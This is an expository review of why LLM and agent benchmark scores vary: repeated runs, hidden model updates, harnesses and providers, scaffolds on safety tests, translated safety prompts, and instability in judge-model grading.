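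Determinism makes a result easier to check but not more accurate. If a model was about equally likely to solve a problem or fail it, fixing the order of the sums means the evaluator sees the same lucky or unlucky outcome every time.

### How far scores move between runs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, so repeated runs of the same task can diverge at many points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing reported faults in real software. They ran three models under two scaffolds and at two temperatures, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs with the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

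A range tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. It was about 1.5 points in several of the set-ups. If two equally good agents both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores on a single run each has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points. One agent will therefore score more than 2 points higher than the other about a third of the time. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run.

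Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, so it would not have given an evaluator a repeatable result. It also changed the score. With one scaffold, the average for the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and then often pursued different solutions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. In one extreme case, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70 on the same task. The paper's explanation is that tasks involving several applications have more decision points, so an early difference has more chances to grow.

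Repeated runs also give different results when a model only has to answer questions. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies, such as asking a model to search through several partial solutions, all with the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. It separately compared 12 models under plain prompts. Every combination was run 30 times, and the six tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, the best strategy beat the second best in 77 per cent of paired runs, and the best model beat the second best in 88 per cent. A comparison based on one run of each of the top two strategies would therefore have failed to show the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time.

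In the same study, "repeat effects", which are shifts that raise or lower the results of a whole run, made up only about 1 per cent of the variance in individual results. This doesn't mean that reruns hardly matter, because luck on single items is counted in the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance. Few runs seem to be good or bad overall, but there are many items that a system gets right only some of the time. This matters less in large tests, since luck of that kind averages out over many items.

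It averages out poorly when a few items carry most of the weight, as they do in programming contests. Codeforces, a website that holds such contests, gives participants an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, and AI developers like to report the rating their model would have had. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested five models three times each on the same eight contests. They worked out each rating from the rank that the model would have reached among the human participants. The mean ratings of three of the models were:

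| Model | Result over three runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 1832, 1503 and 1483 | 349 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | from 1365 to 1580 | 215 |
| Kimi K2 | from 1919 to 1948 | 29 |

MiniMax-M2's Elo rating was 349 points higher in its first run than in its third, and a player with that lead should win 88 per cent of the time. The largest difference in a single contest was 1,348 points, because DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem of a very hard contest in one run and none in another. That one problem changes a mean over eight contests by about 169 points (1,348/8). Three runs are too few to say how stable a model is, and Kimi K2's results may be partly due to luck.

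### How much repetition can improve a score

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured prediction noise, which repetition reduces, and data noise, which it doesn't, for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Every model tried each problem five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 graded attempts. For N problems and R runs, the variance of the score is

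(variance between problems + variance within problems / R) / N

If p is a model's chance of solving a given problem, the variance between problems is the variance of p, and the variance within problems is the average of p(1 − p). Even unlimited repetition removes only the second term, so the variance can shrink at most by the factor

1 + variance within problems / variance between problems

For the median model this factor was 1.34. Margins of error shrink with its square root, so no amount of repetition could have made them more than 14 per cent narrower. For the most variable model the limit was 23 per cent. Repetition could help only this much because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80 per cent of the problems. Even with five runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

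Zhou and colleagues stress that these limits hold for one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Agents may well have more to gain. DeepSWE-preview had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks under one of its scaffolds. With that value, the formula above gives a factor of roughly 2, so margins could shrink by up to 29 per cent.

The limits also apply only to conclusions about new problems. For conclusions about these 99 problems alone, five runs give a margin less than half as wide as one run does. A common mistake is to treat 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results. In this study, that made the margins about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for these 99.

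An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more runs of each problem and more problems. If a new problem costs no more than one attempt by the model, it is best to run each problem once and add as many problems as the budget allows, but good new problems usually cost far more. On this benchmark, the best number of runs per problem was about 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of a problem's cost to an attempt's cost. If a problem costs as much as 100 attempts, that comes to about five runs. Two or three runs per problem are enough to estimate the two variances and tell whether more would help.

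### Average success and consistent success

An average success rate of 60 per cent can describe an agent that always completes the same 60 per cent of its tasks, or one that has a 60 per cent chance of completing any task. The difference matters to a user who needs the same task done every day.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) reports that agents built on GPT-4 succeeded 60 per cent of the time in a single run, but succeeded in all of eight runs on only 25 per cent of tasks. The figures come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Its summary gives the eight-run result for the shop as under 25 per cent with GPT-4o.

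People usually quote the fall from 60 to 25 per cent as a sign of how erratic agents are. It would have been much steeper if chance had decided every attempt alike. With a 60 per cent chance on every task and independent runs, eight successes out of eight would happen 0.6⁸ = 1.7 per cent of the time. The actual figure is about 15 times as high, so the failures must be concentrated on certain tasks. Four invented agents, all with an average of 60 per cent, show what the figures can and can't distinguish:

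| Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | Success in all eight runs | Success in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tasks, with a 60% chance | None | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 24% of tasks | 60% of tasks, with a 60% chance | 16% of tasks | 25% | 84% |
| 25% of tasks | 75% of tasks, with a 47% chance | None | 25% | 99.5% |
| 60% of tasks | None | 40% of tasks | 60% | 60% |

The two agents in the middle rows both match the reported 60 and 25 per cent. One can never do some of the tasks, while the other could do nearly all of them if someone checked its work and let it try again. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the share of tasks solved at least once or, better still, the results for each task.

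Bjarnason and colleagues give all three figures, here for five runs. The percentages in brackets are what independent runs would produce if every task were equally hard for the agent:

| Agent | Average | All five runs | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% (0.5%) | 52.9% (88%) |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% (10%) | 76.2% (99%) |

Both agents are far more consistent than they would be if each were equally likely to solve every task. DeepSWE-preview is still erratic for users, who can rely on it for fewer than half as many tasks as its average suggests.

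The names of these measures cause confusion. Most researchers write pass@k for success in at least one of k attempts and pass^k for success in all of them, but Mehta writes pass@8 for success in all eight. In Mehta's experiment, one agent succeeded on 70.3 per cent of tasks in a single run and on 72.8 per cent in all eight, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same tasks. The eight-run figure comes from a sample of 60 of the 300 tasks, and those 60 may have been easier, but Mehta describes the increase as a drop.

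In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of consistency that is separate from average success. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. With few runs, the measure overstates consistency. A task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving scores 0.2 on average over five runs, because the observed share of successes differs from 50% by chance. Across 15 models released over two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than the share of tasks solved. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness to changed conditions and the agents' ability to predict their own failures, so this finding is not about repeated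 runs alone.

Rare failures are hard to measure this way. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), researchers ran 739 questions ten times each through a company's internal document search system and traced every difference between runs to the step where it first arose. They consider ten runs enough to estimate how often the system succeeds every time, but too few to estimate the rates of rare events. Even a system that fails on a question 26 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of completing ten runs without an error.

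### Days, months and hidden changes

Over longer periods, the system itself may change. Companies can alter a hosted model, which people use over the internet, without changing its name. A new score then reflects a different system, and users may not know it.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a test cheap enough to run every day. It has about 105 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, and a full run over 16 models costs about 50 dollars. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, scores went up and down, with no steady trend for any model. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 per cent over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lower on 23 and 26 August.

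The researchers suggest that changes to the models may explain some of these movements, but ordinary run-to-run variation would look much the same. Suppose a model takes 105 tasks, has a 50% chance of getting each of a quarter of them right, and always gets the same result on the rest. Its daily score would then have a standard deviation of 2.4 points from chance alone. If two such models had true averages of 73 and 72, the weaker would score higher on nearly two days in five. Two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they can't process images and took only the 35 or so text tasks. Chance has a larger effect on their scores because there are fewer tasks.

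Several runs on each day would help to separate the two explanations. If scores differ more between days than within a day, something other than chance has changed. GardenBench tests most models once a day, but the most expensive ones, including the two GPT models above, only every few days or less often. In a trial in July, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly from one day to the next, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The timing suggests that the change may have caused the fall, but a slight difference between single runs is weak evidence.

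Larger changes are easier to detect. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a well-known study of ChatGPT's models, in which GPT-4 identified prime numbers correctly 84 per cent of the time in March 2023 and 51 per cent in June. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 33 points on a test of reasonable size. But a model's answers can change without a loss of ability. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent if half the numbers are prime. GPT-4 may therefore have become worse at arithmetic, or it may have stopped working through the problem and defaulted to one answer, which a different prompt might have corrected.

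Hidden changes also make published research hard to check. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and did not fully reproduce the results of any. Changes to the models are one possible reason, but missing code or data can have the same effect.

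### When the scale changes

A model's score can change because the test has changed. Many organisations publish an index that averages several benchmarks, and replace a benchmark when the best models have nearly reached its maximum score. Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 60 and 50 on four benchmarks, for an index of 70. If the organisation replaces the first with a harder one on which the model scores 30, the index drops to 55, although the model has not changed. Correcting faulty items can also shift scores. To compare models across versions of a test, evaluators need to run the old models on the new version.

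Codeforces ratings for the same model can differ widely. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its model R1, but a later report gave 1,530 for the same version. In their own tests, DeepSeek v3.1 had a rating of 2,070 in second-division contests and 948 in fourth-division contests, which have the easiest problems and different competitors. They conclude that ratings are comparable only when the contests and the rules for submitting answers are the same. A rating reported without those details is hard to interpret, even if it is averaged over many runs.

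### Errors that every run repeats

An experiment by Potatmitis and colleagues separates the two kinds of error. They suspected that some prompts left the required answer format unclear and that the answer-reading software rejected harmless variations. When they improved both, average scores rose for all ten strategies, but the spread between runs stayed about the same. The original scores had been too low, and repeating the test 30 times had not revealed this.

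GardenBench may contain a similar error. It counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. Anthropic's models often added their reasoning although the prompt told them not to, and the test marked those answers wrong even when they contained the right solution. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues defend the rule by saying that following instructions is part of what they test, and this does matter to a company that feeds a model's answers into other software. But they also say that their prompts imitate a person with a quick question, and such a person would hardly mind an extra sentence. Claude Fable 5 scored 14 points below the two leading GPT models, and another year of daily runs would not show how much of that gap is due to format. Finding out would require grading the stored answers for content.

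## Changing the prompt, the software or the language of a test

Researchers can find some errors that reruns miss by changing one condition of the test while keeping the model and the items the same. Recent experiments suggest that prompt wording matters less than it used to, but that the software around a model can change its score by tens of points.

### Prompts and answer formats

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could have large effects. Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone made a difference of 76 percentage points. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing models under several prompts, and Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes in the order of the answer choices could move a model by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking.

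Messing's own MMLU results, from April 2026, varied much less, with four wordings of the prompt giving between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent correct. This doesn't prove that models are no longer sensitive to wording, because the four may not include a bad one. Messing also used only variants that left the task, the answer format and the scoring unchanged. He cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which changes that preserved the meaning of the input explained nearly half of the variation in performance.

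*Why benchmarking is hard*, a post by the research institute Epoch AI, compares four programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from GPQA. No two use exactly the same prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference of about 12 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and runs with identical settings varied about as much. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the prompt matters on this test, though it could easily have missed an effect of two points.

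The software that reads the answers can distort scores more than the prompt can. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that Llama 4 tends to reason at length before giving its final answer. Scoring the last answer in its text instead of the first raised its result on one multiple-choice test from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent. The change made no material difference to the other models, so scoring the first answer would have distorted the ranking as well as Llama 4's score.

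### Scaffolds and providers

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder reports that results with three scaffolds ranged from about 55 to 72 per cent. These gaps are far larger than the standard deviation of about 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of several agents. But scaffolds differ in their tools, prompts and sampling settings all at once, so comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which part caused the difference.

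Changes in test set-up make it hard to judge progress from the scores that developers publish. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic's set-up for SWE-bench Verified changed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company used 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Opus 4.7, with reasoning effort at its maximum. Some of the change in scores between versions may come from these choices, and running the older models under the newest set-up would show how much.

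An open model's score can also depend on which company runs it, since many companies offer the same model over the internet. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond through several of these providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent with some of the 15 providers and below 40 per cent with others.

Much of the gap between providers' scores may consist of missing answers, so it does not show that some providers serve a model half as good. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, some returned empty or unfinished answers, and some capped the length of answers below the limit they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do for its published scores. Other faults are harder to notice. The service that relayed requests to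 Amazon Bedrock did not pass on the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so all three levels of effort gave the same performance. Epoch AI also found more problems with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models, and evaluators are under the most pressure to publish when a model has just come out.

The interface through which an evaluator sends requests can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer quoted by Epoch AI, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reports that its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3 per cent. Both companies benefit from higher scores, so independent runs would be better evidence.

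### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. In September 2026, the foundation behind the test published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using its earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so it helps to see all the results:

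| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and about 80 at low effort. Effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but hardly changes them with the adapter, where every score is close to the ceiling. An evaluator who had used only one harness would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about reasoning effort.

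According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal interface, which favours no provider, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize intends to publish both, with labels, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under the minimal conditions too.

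Two months earlier, OpenAI had criticised the original harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains its models and serves them to customers.

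OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it. Those results don't show whether the Standard harness puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. That would require results for several companies' models on both harnesses.

The two scores soon caused confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9 per cent figure, and many reports compared it with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra's lead is still very large, at 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent gain come from the change of harness and reasoning effort.

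### Safety scores with and without scaffolds

Most safety benchmarks put questions to a bare model, although companies often deploy models inside scaffolds. Gringras gave the same questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in four ways:

- Direct: the model simply answers.
- ReAct: the model reasons in a loop and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once.
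- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts without seeing the whole, and a final call combines the results.

Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for repeating common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 answers.

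On average, 75.9 per cent of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent under ReAct, 75.0 under multi-agent and 68.6 under map-reduce. Only map-reduce lowered the average by more than a point, but some larger changes cancelled out in the averages. The critic lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy questions while Llama 4 gained 18.8. In a separate control test of factual knowledge about AI, map-reduce switched 31 per cent of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but the average changed by less than a point.

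Part of the fall under map-reduce has a simple cause. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts almost never saw the options. Gringras therefore reran 200 questions with the options added to every call. The number of safe answers out of 200 was:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
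| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 90 per cent of the loss for Opus 4.6, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery. Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

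The result depends heavily on how the scaffold is built. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version of map-reduce lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a common toolkit for agents, included the original question in every call and lost 4. If a company's customers ask open questions, there are no answer options for a scaffold to drop, so the average fall of 7.3 points is weak evidence of how a scaffold would affect its product.

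Gringras also put 220 items to five models in both multiple-choice and open form. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7 per cent with answer options to 53.3 per cent without them. On MMLU, the share of correct answers fell from 85.4 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 ranked first on sycophancy with options, but Opus 4.6 ranked first without them. Software graded the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and grading.

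Another experiment kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Strong warnings about bias lowered the BBQ scores of all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). Much of the loss came from questions whose answer is plainly in the passage, where the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4 to 31.6 per cent. A reader who saw only the lower scores could easily have concluded that the models had become more biased rather than more hesitant to answer.

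Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate how reliable a model's average over the four benchmarks would be if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

The interval is so wide because the calculation uses only five models. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because a different version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions in its place. The interval comes from redrawing five models at random, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times. Only about 4 per cent of such draws contain all five models, so the results vary widely. The estimate itself is also unstable, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, while a method that can include Gemini 3 Pro gives 0.37.

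Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on a single combined safety score. This is reasonable, because anyone who relies on such a score should show that it is dependable. But the data are compatible with a coefficient of almost 0.9, so they don't show that the score is undependable. The largest source of variance was that different models did well on different benchmarks. This may be a real difference between the models, as there is no obvious reason why a model that avoids stereotypes should also avoid sycophancy. Separate scores for bias and sycophancy could each be reliable even if their average is not.

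Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the average reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. An independent team would need to repeat the work to rule out subtler effects.

### Translated tests

When a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, the model may be weaker in Swahili, or the translation may have distorted the question. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) try to tell these explanations apart. They tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They collected ten answers from each combination to each request in each language, about 1.9 million in total.

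In their extension of item response theory, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The other symbols stand for:

- θ, the model's general tendency to answer safely
- δ, how much better or worse that model does in this language than in English
- β, the difficulty of the request in English
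- γ, the extra difficulty that the language adds for all models and requests
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1 and a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of a request by 3 in English. The model then answers safely 95 per cent of the time. If the figure in Swahili is 82 per cent, the difference between ability and difficulty has shrunk to 1.5. The cause could be a δ of −1.5, meaning the model is weaker in Swahili, or a τ of 1.5, meaning there is a problem with the translated request. A single result isn't enough to tell which. If the model is weaker, it should also do worse on other requests in Swahili, but other models may not. If the translation is faulty, other models should do worse on the same request, and this model's answers to other requests should be unaffected.

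To make the languages comparable, the team picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for these. They describe this as a heuristic and checked it on simulated data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that any such comparison requires models of equal ability in each language, and equal ability is hard to define when the language itself affects performance. The method also could not detect if a translator made every request in Swahili harder by the same amount, because the whole effect would go into γ and look like a difficulty of the language.

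English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 combinations, which contradicts a common belief that models are least safe in languages with little training data. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of the requests in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. A model might seem safe in Bengali because it did not understand the request, so Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers. They found such signs in only 2.2 per cent of cases, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Many of the 22 combinations are the same model at different temperatures, and 16 are versions of Grok, so they are not independent evidence.

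Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced very large values. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, finds that translation errors are consistently associated with lower accuracy on translated benchmarks, even after allowing for faults in the English originals. The two findings may be compatible, because a request for help with a theft is still recognisable in a clumsy translation, whereas one wrong word in an exam question can change the right answer.

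Translation might also make a test easier, if traces of the English original help models that learned mostly from English text. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested this idea on Chinese benchmarks with three methods and got conflicting results. In a comparison with questions written in Chinese, which covered six models, the effect depended on the model family, so no single correction for translation would suit every model.

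### Error or real difference

Some of these differences are errors whatever the evaluator wants to know, such as when the software reads the wrong part of Llama 4's answer. Whether others are errors depends on the evaluator's question. If a provider drops a third of its requests, the resulting score is misleading about the model but informative for a customer of that provider. Likewise, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent can both be correct scores for Astra with different kinds of memory, but it is an error to report either without specifying the kind of memory.

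Testing models under the same conditions removes one source of confusion. Epoch AI recommends using a common scaffold to compare models, because an evaluator who tunes the scaffold separately for each model may end up fitting it to the test. It recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do, although this makes the results harder to reproduce.

Identical conditions can still affect models unequally. Epoch AI reports that its standard tests run OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface. OpenAI advises against this and recommends its newer interface, which can carry reasoning from one step to the next. A shared setting like this keeps the procedure uniform but may hide what some models can do.

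The experiments show that the score depends on the condition, but not which condition gives the true score. They also don't show how scores would change under untested conditions. The safety experiments covered bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals, but Gringras did not test whether scaffolds have similar effects on dangerous abilities or deception.

Testing every combination is impractical. Six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks make 96 combinations, and ten languages would make 960. The purpose of the test can guide evaluators in choosing which to run. A company that plans to use one model in one scaffold can test that system in its customers' languages. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe in general has a harder task, because a good average may hide a scaffold or language in which the model does badly. For that purpose, the worst result among the likely conditions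 is more useful than the mean.

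## Language models as graders

Evaluators use judge models for open-ended answers, such as essays or advice, because no simple rule can grade them and having experts grade thousands of answers is slow and expensive. The judge and its instructions are then part of the test conditions, like the prompt or the harness.

### How a judge model grades

With a rubric, the judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, or checks it against a list of points that a good answer should contain. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The evaluator then averages the scores, or calculates how often each system beats a fixed baseline. Careful evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because some judges favour one position.

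Judge models are cheaper and faster than people, and on some tasks their judgements often match people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and others in which strong judge models matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80 per cent of the time. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with people in that study about as often as people agreed with each other.

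*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models under several designs and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. When the judges had to classify 600 answers as right or wrong, the design rarely affected their accuracy, but it did affect their leniency. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy can stay the same because a stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones.

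### Stable totals and unstable verdicts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied only the judging of a fixed set of answers. The experiment used the 500 coding and mathematics prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, each with one answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1, at a temperature of zero, compared each pair in both orders on a five-step scale. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win for the model the average favoured, or a tie if it favoured neither.

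GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in three runs with the default instructions. Yet an average of 21.2 per cent of the prompts switched between win, loss and tie from one run to another.

The total hardly moved because the changes in outcome mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change were worth half a win, 105 changes in the same direction would shift the total by about 10 points, but the net change of seven shifts it by only 0.7. Averaging over prompts cancels most of the random error in the total but does not make individual verdicts more accurate.

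Yorke also tested three changes to the instructions, alone and in combination: putting accuracy ahead of helpfulness, asking for the verdict without any reasoning, and describing the task as coding assistance. The table compares four of the seven altered set-ups with the default. The last column estimates the effect of the instructions themselves, after subtracting the average rate at which verdicts change when the two set-ups are rerun unchanged.

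| Set-up | Change in total | Outcomes that differ from default | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

The accuracy-first instructions changed many outcomes but not the total. In a separate experiment in May, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3 per cent of outcomes but moved the total by only 0.2 points. The verdict-only judge was much more repeatable than the default and called 43.5 per cent ties, compared with the default's 18.5 per cent. Its prompt left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause of these differences. Yorke had almost no independent labels, so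 could not determine which set-up was more accurate.

Most of the 21.2 per cent of outcomes that changed on a rerun moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0 per cent of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, which makes close calls common. Where the judge had shown no preference, 43 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5 per cent where its preference was strong.

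Other judges have been more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero, and between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of their verdicts changed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1 per cent of them.

How much a judge's inconsistency between runs matters depends on how its verdicts are used. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs, although two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. In Yorke's three default runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. Averaging many verdicts can reduce the effect of inconsistency, but a company that uses single verdicts to flag unsafe answers or as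 training data doesn't get that benefit.

### How much depends on the choice of judge

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's score, the variance was 0.634 between questions, 0.076 between repeated answers to a question, 0.339 between judges and 0.564 for the remainder. Averaging over the 80 questions reduces the question, repeated-answer and remainder variances to a total of 0.016. With a single judge, the variance between judges stays at 0.339, which is about 95 per cent of the variance in the final score. This share was above 94 per cent for all five models.

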